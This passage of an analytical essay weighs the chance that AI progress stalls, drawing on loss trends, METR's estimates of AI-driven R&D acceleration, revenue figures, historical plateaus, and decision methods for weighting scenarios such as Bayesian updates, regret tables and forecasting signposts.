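where C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute removes only 11% of the loss above E. Larger models have therefore always brought diminishing returns, and companies made up for this by increasing compute exponentially. The argument for a stall needs something more, either that returns are now falling faster than the formula predicts or that the best models are already close to E.

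OpenAI's loss data seemed to support that argument for years. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's results back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone judging by this curve alone in late 2025 would have said that AI had stalled. But OpenAI's models had become far more capable because the company had turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to correct answers. AI can keep improving after one method plateaus, as long as developers have another.

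Then the loss began to fall quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by 2% a year before the change and by 14% a year after it.

OpenAI may have been catching up. The forum commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the average over the whole period, about 0.045 a year, is a better guide to the future than the recent rate. That average is twice the slow rate but less than a third of the fast one. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of the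 measurement. The test set is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI got more out of each operation or just used more of them.

Lower loss doesn't translate directly into ability, either. Kaplan notes that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which might explain why loss broke its trend while two indices of benchmark scores did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). On any of these readings, though, OpenAI's pretraining is better than it was a year ago, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that pretraining has no room left to improve.

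### When the answers can't be checked

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. Hobbs and colleagues report that its gains appear to carry over to other work less well than those from pretraining. If so, AI could keep getting better at proofs and software while its judgment hardly improved, and progress on some kinds of work would stall. That would fit METR's finding that when its staff asked models to design evaluations, none of the results was useful. The recovery in pretraining makes such a stall less likely, because gains from pretraining tend to be more general.

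Another worry is how long reinforcement learning can keep growing faster than total training compute. If it takes up 10% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, it would use the entire budget after two and a half years. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the total. Hobbs and colleagues expected growth to slow for this reason by 2026. In early 2026 a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the doubling time for task lengths would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 it was still 3.6 months. The prediction could still come true in 2027, but it is for slower progress rather than a stall.

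### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Suppose each halving of the compute needed for a given result takes twice as much research as the one before. If the last halving took eight months and the research effort stays the same, the next will take 16 months, then 32, then 64. Progress would never quite stop, but after a few years it would be so slow that few users would notice it. AI companies have avoided this so far by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Whether they can keep avoiding it now depends on whether AI can supply the extra research.

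METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that it can. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

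| Measure | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Speed-up on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Speed-up if models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for judging the chance of a stall. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) believes METR found no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, but outsiders can't check this.

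Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress requires much more than double the research. If better algorithms and more compute used to contribute equally, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. If algorithmic research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, tripling its output through labour alone takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest ideas have also been disappearing faster.

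That last adjustment matters most for a stall. AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at double its old pace. If AI tools stopped getting better at research, progress would slow towards its old rate and perhaps below it. Some parts of research may also be hard to speed up. In Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's figures, which some of his METR colleagues dispute, even instant coding could at most double output if other work had taken half the time and nothing could substitute for it.

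Critics have also questioned whether the acceleration is due to AI at all. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, responded to METR's report by comparing individual companies on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain from reasoning training a year later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that METR's data also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. One-off gains like these may be more likely to run out than gains from a growing research workforce of AI systems.

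Epoch AI's public index doesn't settle the question. Its best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, which was above that trend and five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later, but two models above the trend could mean either a one-time jump or a steeper trend.

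Google DeepMind's experience is the best evidence against a general acceleration. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. Six weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab may have changed quickly, or he may have meant that AI's help is now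 essential but does not speed up progress. The October figures are stronger evidence than his interview remark.

Steady progress is not a sign of a stall. But if DeepMind's October account holds across the industry, companies still depend on adding chips and people to make up for new ideas being harder to find, which would leave them more vulnerable to a stall when either stops growing.

### Revenue and spending

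Hobbs and colleagues estimate that the cost of compute for training a leading model grew 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that scaling beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Investors will pay for that only if they expect AI companies to earn it back.

Until recently, revenue grew faster than this cost. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's growth has since faltered. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Threefold annual growth would have added about $10 billion in that time. OpenAI, however, says its revenue is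 growing rapidly.

OpenAI's losses make the flat months more worrying. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts the company's third-quarter adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. But that quarter's revenue had almost tripled from a year earlier. Two months is also a short time, and OpenAI's customers may have switched to competitors rather than given up on AI.

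If investors stopped covering the losses, OpenAI would have to cut its spending by about half. Halving its compute would undo only six months of fourfold annual growth. But the company would protect the chips that serve paying customers, so it would cut research compute by more than half. Fewer experiments would yield fewer efficiency gains. New models would then improve less, giving customers less reason to pay more and investors less reason to return. A crash could therefore bring on both the compute and algorithm limits years before power ran short.

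A crash would cause a full stall only if every well-funded developer cut back. Google can pay for research out of its other businesses, and bankrupt companies would sell their chips cheaply to whoever was still training models. A crash therefore seems more likely to cause a few years of slower progress than a complete stop, though a short stall is plausible.

### Political limits

Public opposition to AI infrastructure is already strong. US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). But such votes mostly make companies build elsewhere or later. Hobbs and colleagues describe a data centre project in Chile that paused until its owners had dealt with concerns about water. Newer designs need no fresh supply of water.

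A national or international limit could do much more, keeping AI abilities flat even if money, chips and ideas were plentiful. But it would have to cover training as well as release, apply in every country with a leading developer and last for years. A cap on training compute would also weaken over time. If algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold a year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations to train when the cap began could be matched with fewer than 10²⁵ five years later.

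Pachocki's proposal avoids that problem. He wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but argues that basing limits on loss has drawbacks. These proposals would pace progress, which would resume after each check. The Swift Centre's forecasters gave the one-year delay a 19% chance, but even that delay would not require abilities to stop improving.

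### Aircraft, antibiotics and the AI winters

People who expect a stall often point to technologies that levelled off. These examples can show how a plateau happens, but not how common plateaus are, because people choose them for having plateaued.

Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960 because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which makes each extra knot expensive. Engineers understood this well before then, but many planners still expected supersonic travel to take over, and airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. Engineers could build a faster airliner, but too few customers would pay for it. AI has no known equivalent of the sound barrier, where the cost of improvement suddenly jumps. But if most customers decided that a cheap model was good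 enough, companies could lose the revenue that pays for better ones.

Antibiotics are a closer match for the worry about data and ideas. Scientists discovered most of the classes in use today between about 1940 and 1970, many of them by screening soil microbes. Then the screens kept turning up the same compounds. Alexander Fleming had warned in 1945 that bacteria could become resistant to penicillin, but drug companies still expected to find new drugs. In the 1990s they hoped that bacterial genomes would provide fresh targets. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne et al., 2007) reports that GlaxoSmithKline ran about 70 large screens between 1995 and 2001 and got only five promising leads. Low sales added to the problem, because doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve.

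AI developers also drew on one rich source, the text of the internet. Unlike the antibiotic researchers, they found a second productive method, reinforcement learning, before the first stopped producing gains, though that doesn't guarantee they will find a third. They also sell a product that customers use more as it improves.

The AI winters were two periods, beginning in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, when funders lost faith in AI. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government's research funders that methods which worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities grew too fast. Britain then cut its support. The second winter followed when companies found that expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules, were costly to maintain. In 1984, while funding was still plentiful, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky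 and Roger Schank had warned that a winter was coming.

Lighthill's technical objection applies much less to systems that complete week-long software tasks. AI development still depends on funders' patience, and the sums are far larger, although today's developers also have paying customers. The AI winters also did not stop all progress. Chess programs kept getting stronger through the second one, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

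## How much weight a stall scenario deserves

A stall is plausible because it could come about in several ways and other technologies have levelled off before. Forecasts of continued progress are also uncertain, and forecasters' dates differ by decades. These points don't by themselves show that "AI stalls" and "AI keeps improving" deserve about the same weight.

Calling a stall scenario "plausible" only rules out a probability near zero. Hobbs and colleagues wrote that the evidence was insufficient to discount any of their four scenarios, which could be true of an event with a 5% chance or a 50% chance. The uncertainty of forecasts doesn't justify giving a stall much weight either, because much of that uncertainty is about how fast AI will improve, and some of it is about progress faster than the median forecast.

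The argument shows that a stall deserves some weight and that extrapolating a trend without allowing for one is overconfident, but it doesn't show how much weight a stall should get.

### A quarter each

A reader given four scenarios and no probabilities may simply assign 25% to each. Climate researchers once did something similar. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published 35 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and declined to call any the most likely. In their 2001 paper *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, Wigley and Raper assumed that all 35 were equally likely. They ran 109,375 simulations combining the scenarios with other uncertainties, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. From these they estimated a 90% chance that, without climate policies, the world would warm by between 1.7°C and 4.9°C from 1990 to 2100.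 The IPCC's full range was 1.4°C to 5.8°C.

Wigley and Raper's interval depends partly on how many high-emission scenarios the IPCC happened to include, though it looks like an ordinary forecast. They wrote that their assumption of equally likely scenarios needed further investigation.

Applied to AI, the same rule of equal weights gives a different probability of a stall for each publisher. One of the OECD's four scenarios is a stall, so the probability is 25%. None of the five scenarios that the UK Government Office for Science published in 2026 is a stall, so the probability is 0%. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five groups of scenarios, and its Plateau group has two endings. In "A Bright Winter", a large training run in 2027 achieves little and progress stalls in 2028. In "Decentralised Mayhem", AI research gets further before cyber incidents and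 slower model development hold it back. If only "A Bright Winter" counts as a stall, weighting the five groups equally, and then the two endings equally, gives a probability of 10%.

Scenario writers also choose futures for their usefulness. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, which give 512 possible combinations of answers. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. Its stated reason was that misuse matters more for policy, not that these futures were unlikely. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), an earlier set from the Government Office for Science, deliberately excluded largely favourable futures. The number of stall scenarios in a set therefore reflects what its writers thought worth discussing.

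### Counting a stall once

The numbers in this example and the two after it are illustrative. Suppose a model that extends current trends gives a milestone a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and that the model assumes no stall. If there is a 20% chance that AI stalls before reaching the milestone, the unconditional forecast is

0.8 × 90% = 72%

If a prediction market puts the same milestone at 72%, its traders have presumably already allowed for a stall, so lowering the figure by a fifth, to 58%, would count the stall twice.

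Whether to adjust a published forecast depends on what it leaves out:

| Forecast | What a reader still has to allow for |
|---|---|
| Metaculus community dates | Nothing |
| AI Impacts' survey | Major disruptions to science, such as a world war |
| AI Futures Project | Substantial deliberate slowdowns |
| An extrapolation of METR's time horizons | Any stall, slowdown or speed-up |

A temporary delay needs a different adjustment because it postpones the milestone without ruling it out. In Oscar's calculation for deliberate pacing, the average delay was about eight months, twice the median, because a small chance of a long delay raises the average.

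### A stall that should already have begun

Suppose that in late 2025 a reader gave a 20% chance to AI's software abilities stalling soon afterwards, as in the OECD's scenario. In 2026, METR measured time horizons well above that scenario's ceiling. Say these measurements had a 2% chance of occurring if AI had stalled, since METR's tasks could be badly flawed, and a 60% chance if it hadn't. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of the stall:

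(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.8%

The conclusion is fairly robust. A reader who initially gave a stall a 50% chance would end at 3%. One who started at 20% but thought a stall had a 10% chance of producing these measurements would end at 4%. Only a reader who made both changes would end as high as 14%.

Repeating the calculation for each new METR result would be wrong. Two results this strong would lower the 20% to about 0.03% if they were independent, but METR's results share many tasks and methods, so a flaw in one probably affects the others.

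The same evidence changes the weights of the OECD's other scenarios. In the table below, a reader starts by giving each of the four scenarios a 25% chance. The chances in the third column are again made up, though they average 60% across the three scenarios without a stall.

| Scenario | Starting weight | Chance of the 2026 measurements | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 25% | 2% | 1% |
| Slows | 25% | 40% | 22% |
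| Continues | 25% | 65% | 36% |
| Accelerates | 25% | 75% | 41% |

So even if equal weights were reasonable in 2025, they aren't now. But this update applies only to software. Driving may still be below its ceiling, and a reader who gave robotics its own 20% chance of stalling should have changed that estimate much less.

### A stall that is still to come

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a stall begins. The chance of at least one in the four years from 2027 to 2030 is

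1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

Rapid progress in 2026 does little to lower this figure, because a stall could still start in 2028. It can slightly reduce the estimated yearly chance. One simple method treats the 10% as one stall observed in ten years. Another year without a stall makes it one in eleven, or 9.1%, and five such years make it one in fifteen, or 6.7%. The year of measurements that cut the chance of a stall after 2025 from 20% to below 1% therefore cuts the yearly chance of a new one by only about a percentage point.

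The yearly chance of a stall may also change for reasons unrelated to past progress. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. If that is close to the maximum, the fivefold yearly growth they report would reach it in three years, and a stall would be more likely after that than before.

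A later stall would also leave the world with much better AI. The table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours in late 2026 and assumes that it doubles at the old, slower rate of once every seven months until the stall.

| Stall begins in | Chance | Cumulative chance | Horizon at the start of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 1 working week |
| 2028 | 9% | 19% | 3 working weeks |
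| 2029 | 8% | 27% | 11 working weeks |
| 2030 | 7% | 34% | 35 working weeks |

Most of the 34% is for stalls in which software agents can do projects that take a person several weeks or months. The OECD's stall scenario, where AI needs a lot of human support even for short tasks, doesn't describe any of these stalls well. A planner who gives a stall this decade a substantial probability still has to prepare for AI much more capable than that of 2026.

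### The case for planning without probabilities

Research on decisions under deep uncertainty gives scenario planners a better defence than equal weights. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls uncertainty deep when experts or the people affected don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces in a situation interact, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. All three conditions apply to AI. Forecasters disagree about whether AI's contribution to its own development will keep growing, and their dates for AGI are decades apart. People also disagree about whether a world in which AI does most work would be good.

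RAND, a US research institute, argues that "predict-then-act" planning is dangerous in such cases. A plan designed around the best forecast may do badly if the forecast is wrong, and stating the forecast as a precise number makes it easier to forget how little evidence supports it. Forecasters have only two AI winters to learn from, and AI was a tiny industry during both. Estimates for events nobody has seen can also depend heavily on how the question is worded.

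In the argument over the IPCC's emissions scenarios, the climate researchers Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its AI scenarios probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it. Leaving out probabilities has a real benefit, because a minister who reads that a stall has a 7% chance may stop reading, even if her budget depends on taxes from AI companies.

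The alternative is to start from a proposed policy and test it in many possible futures. Planners look for the conditions under which it fails, then change the policy or decide in advance what to do if those conditions appear. They aim for a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best choice in any of them. People who will never agree about when AGI will arrive may still agree on such a policy.

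GO-Science used its 2024 scenarios in this way. They ranged from highly capable but unpredictable AI to "AI Disappoints", where AI improves more slowly than many people expected and investors lose interest. GO-Science found three areas where action would help across the scenarios: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely and effectively, and working with other countries. But few governments would object to any of these. On harder questions, such as how openly available powerful models should be and whether to slow development, GO-Science could only describe trade-offs. Governments most need to know how likely each future is when they decide these harder questions.

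### The weights inside a plan

The climate scientist Schneider (2001) argued the opposite in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, two months before Grubler and Nakicenovic. He thought that assessing the likelihood of warming had to come first. According to *Deep uncertainty*, the lecture notes for the university course CEVE 421/521, he warned that anyone who wants to emphasise the extremes can easily misuse scenarios without probabilities. He preferred even highly uncertain probabilities to none.

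Forecasters can add that planners can't avoid probabilities, because choosing a plan implies some view of how likely the futures are. In an invented example, a government department wants to use AI to process applications. It can sign a ten-year contract for a system built around 2026 models, or buy a service one year at a time. Separately, it can train its staff to use AI and check the AI's work. The table shows the net benefit of each option, in millions of dollars, if AI progress stalls from 2027 until the ten-year contract ends and if it continues.

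| Choice | AI stalls | AI keeps improving |
|---|---|---|
| Train staff | +2 | +3 |
| Ten-year contract | +7 | −2 |
| One-year contracts | +2 | +2 |

The department can approve the training without estimating the chance of a stall, because the training will be useful either way. If AI stalls, existing systems will keep spreading and staff will work with them for years. If AI improves, staff will need to check its more ambitious work.

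The ten-year contract pays off only in a stall, because otherwise the department is stuck with an obsolete system. If p is the chance of a stall, the long contract is better than buying one year at a time when

7p − 2(1 − p) > 2

or when p is above 44%. By signing it, the department acts as if a stall were at least that likely, even if nobody at the meeting mentioned a probability.

Some methods for planning without probabilities have the same problem. A popular one picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for that future. The ten-year contract has a regret of 0 in a stall and 4 otherwise, while one-year contracts have a regret of 5 in a stall and 0 otherwise. A planner using this rule therefore signs the ten-year contract. With two choices and two futures, the rule always gives the same answer as weighting the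 futures equally, at 50% each.

Planners can publish the 44% threshold and let people compare it with their own estimates. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 34% should both prefer one-year contracts, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. This works well whenever most estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. It still requires rough probabilities, but not precise ones.

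Forecasters' other complaint, that nobody can score a scenario without a probability or date, is harder to answer. No outcome can contradict someone who only calls a stall plausible. If a forecaster instead gives a stall by 2028 a 30% chance, readers can eventually use her record to judge whether to trust her next estimate.

### Small weights and large stakes

A scenario's weight is its probability, and its stakes are how much a decision would gain or lose if the scenario came true. A planner needs both. Suppose a finance ministry is counting on AI-driven growth to pay for pensions. It can spend $2 billion on arrangements that would save $40 billion if AI stalled, which is worthwhile if the chance of a stall is above 5%. A ministry that put the chance at 10% should buy them, even though it expects AI to keep improving. The same 10% would be far too low to justify the ten-year contract.

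Oscar suggests that deliberate pacing might raise the chance that top-expert-level AI (TED-AI) has not arrived by the end of 2028 from about 20% to about 40%. Safety work that needs several years to produce results would then be about twice as valuable as without pacing. But he still considers work aimed at very early arrival important, because early arrival remains likely enough and such work could have an unusually large effect.

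He also warns against treating pacing and danger as independent. Governments are more likely to impose a long delay after an AI-caused disaster, and disasters are more likely where AI is more dangerous. Futures without pacing are therefore somewhat safer than a simple combination of the two risks implies. Similarly, a stall may coincide with a greater need for money. If a financial crash causes the stall, tax revenue will fall just as AI stops improving, so the ministry would need its pension savings more than the probability of a stall alone suggests.

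### Scenarios beside forecasts in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the most prominent document to put the OECD's stall scenario next to numerical forecasts. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to this second edition, which came out in February 2026 and makes no policy recommendations.

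In their chapter on capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues calculate that if time horizons kept doubling every seven months, AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, with an 80% success rate. They also cite a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

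The chapter then presents all four OECD scenarios without probabilities. Bengio and colleagues write that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely", though they say current trends are consistent with continued improvement. Readers get two estimates of how likely a sharp acceleration is, but learn only that a stall is plausible.

Summaries leave out even more of the context. *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), lists slowing or levelling off alongside faster paths without giving their probabilities. A policymaker who reads only that summary could easily treat them all as equally likely.

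The Report is also not a second, independent judgment that a stall is plausible, because the OECD developed the scenarios with the Report's writers. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, including Bengio, who chairs the Report, and six of its senior advisers. Lack of consensus doesn't mean the scenarios have equal support, since those nine experts' own expectations for 2030 matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios.

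The Report's forecasts for software and FrontierMath gave levels and dates, so anyone can see that they have already proved too cautious. The stall scenario has been at least as wrong about software, but readers have to go to the OECD's own paper to find a ceiling that shows this.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that policymakers need contingency plans for several scenarios. They also recommend watching evaluations on real-world tasks, the rate of new algorithmic ideas and new kinds of ability. This is good advice, but they don't say which results would indicate that a stall is more or less likely.

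### Early signs of a stall

In 2020, the political scientist J. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a way to fill that gap. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) explains that planners first write several scenarios, then forecasters answer clusters of short-term questions that indicate which one is emerging. Good Judgment's *A Better Crystal Ball* quotes Scoblic and Tetlock's promise of "regular updates as to which one is likely to emerge". For the COVID-19 pandemic, the scenarios might include a quick return to normal life and years of disruption that reverse globalisation.

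The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) applied a similar method to AI and nuclear weapons. The institute imagined worst cases and identified the trends that would have to combine to produce them. It then worked with Metaculus on questions about each trend, and professional forecasters answered them with help from nuclear and policy specialists.

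Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (2026), a joint paper by RAND and Metaculus, sets out a full procedure in which planners agree on a topic, write scenarios, and break each one into drivers and observable signals. They turn the signals into questions that can resolve, and keep those whose answers would be most useful for a decision. They revise the scenarios as forecasts change, re-examine their assumptions when a question resolves in a surprising way, and brief policymakers in time for the next planning round.

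For an AI stall, one such question might be whether the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index will rise by less than three points in 2027, when it had recently been rising by about 14 a year. Suppose a stall has a 10% chance of beginning in early 2027. If it does, a rise this small has a 70% chance, and otherwise it has a 5% chance. The possible results are:

| Result at the end of 2027 | Chance that a stall has begun |
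|---|---|
| Rise of less than three points | 61% |
| Rise of three points or more | 3% |

The question is useful to the department with the two contracts because a small rise would take the chance of a stall past its 44% threshold. The answers to many other questions that sound relevant would not change the department's choice. For example, if a 20% fall in AI companies' share prices has a 50% chance in a stall and a 30% chance otherwise, such a fall would raise the chance of a stall from 10% to only 16%, well below the threshold.

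Forecasts of the signal can help before the year is over. Under these assumptions, a rise of less than three points initially has an 11.5% chance. If forecasters put it at 40% by mid-2027, the implied chance of a stall would be about 26%. That wouldn't justify the ten-year contract, but it would be a reason to postpone any other purchase that depends on rapid progress.

This method would not replace the scenarios. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that intelligence analysts add forecasting to scenario planning. Forecasters can answer only the questions that someone thinks to ask, and a scenario may reveal a cause of a stall that nobody has written a question about.

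Institutions have been slow to build anything permanent around these ideas. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress together with outside experts to discuss warning signs of more general AI and "no-regrets" actions for the US government. But the RAND programme that produced *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* has since closed, and its site, where several thousand people submitted forecasts, is now a read-only archive.
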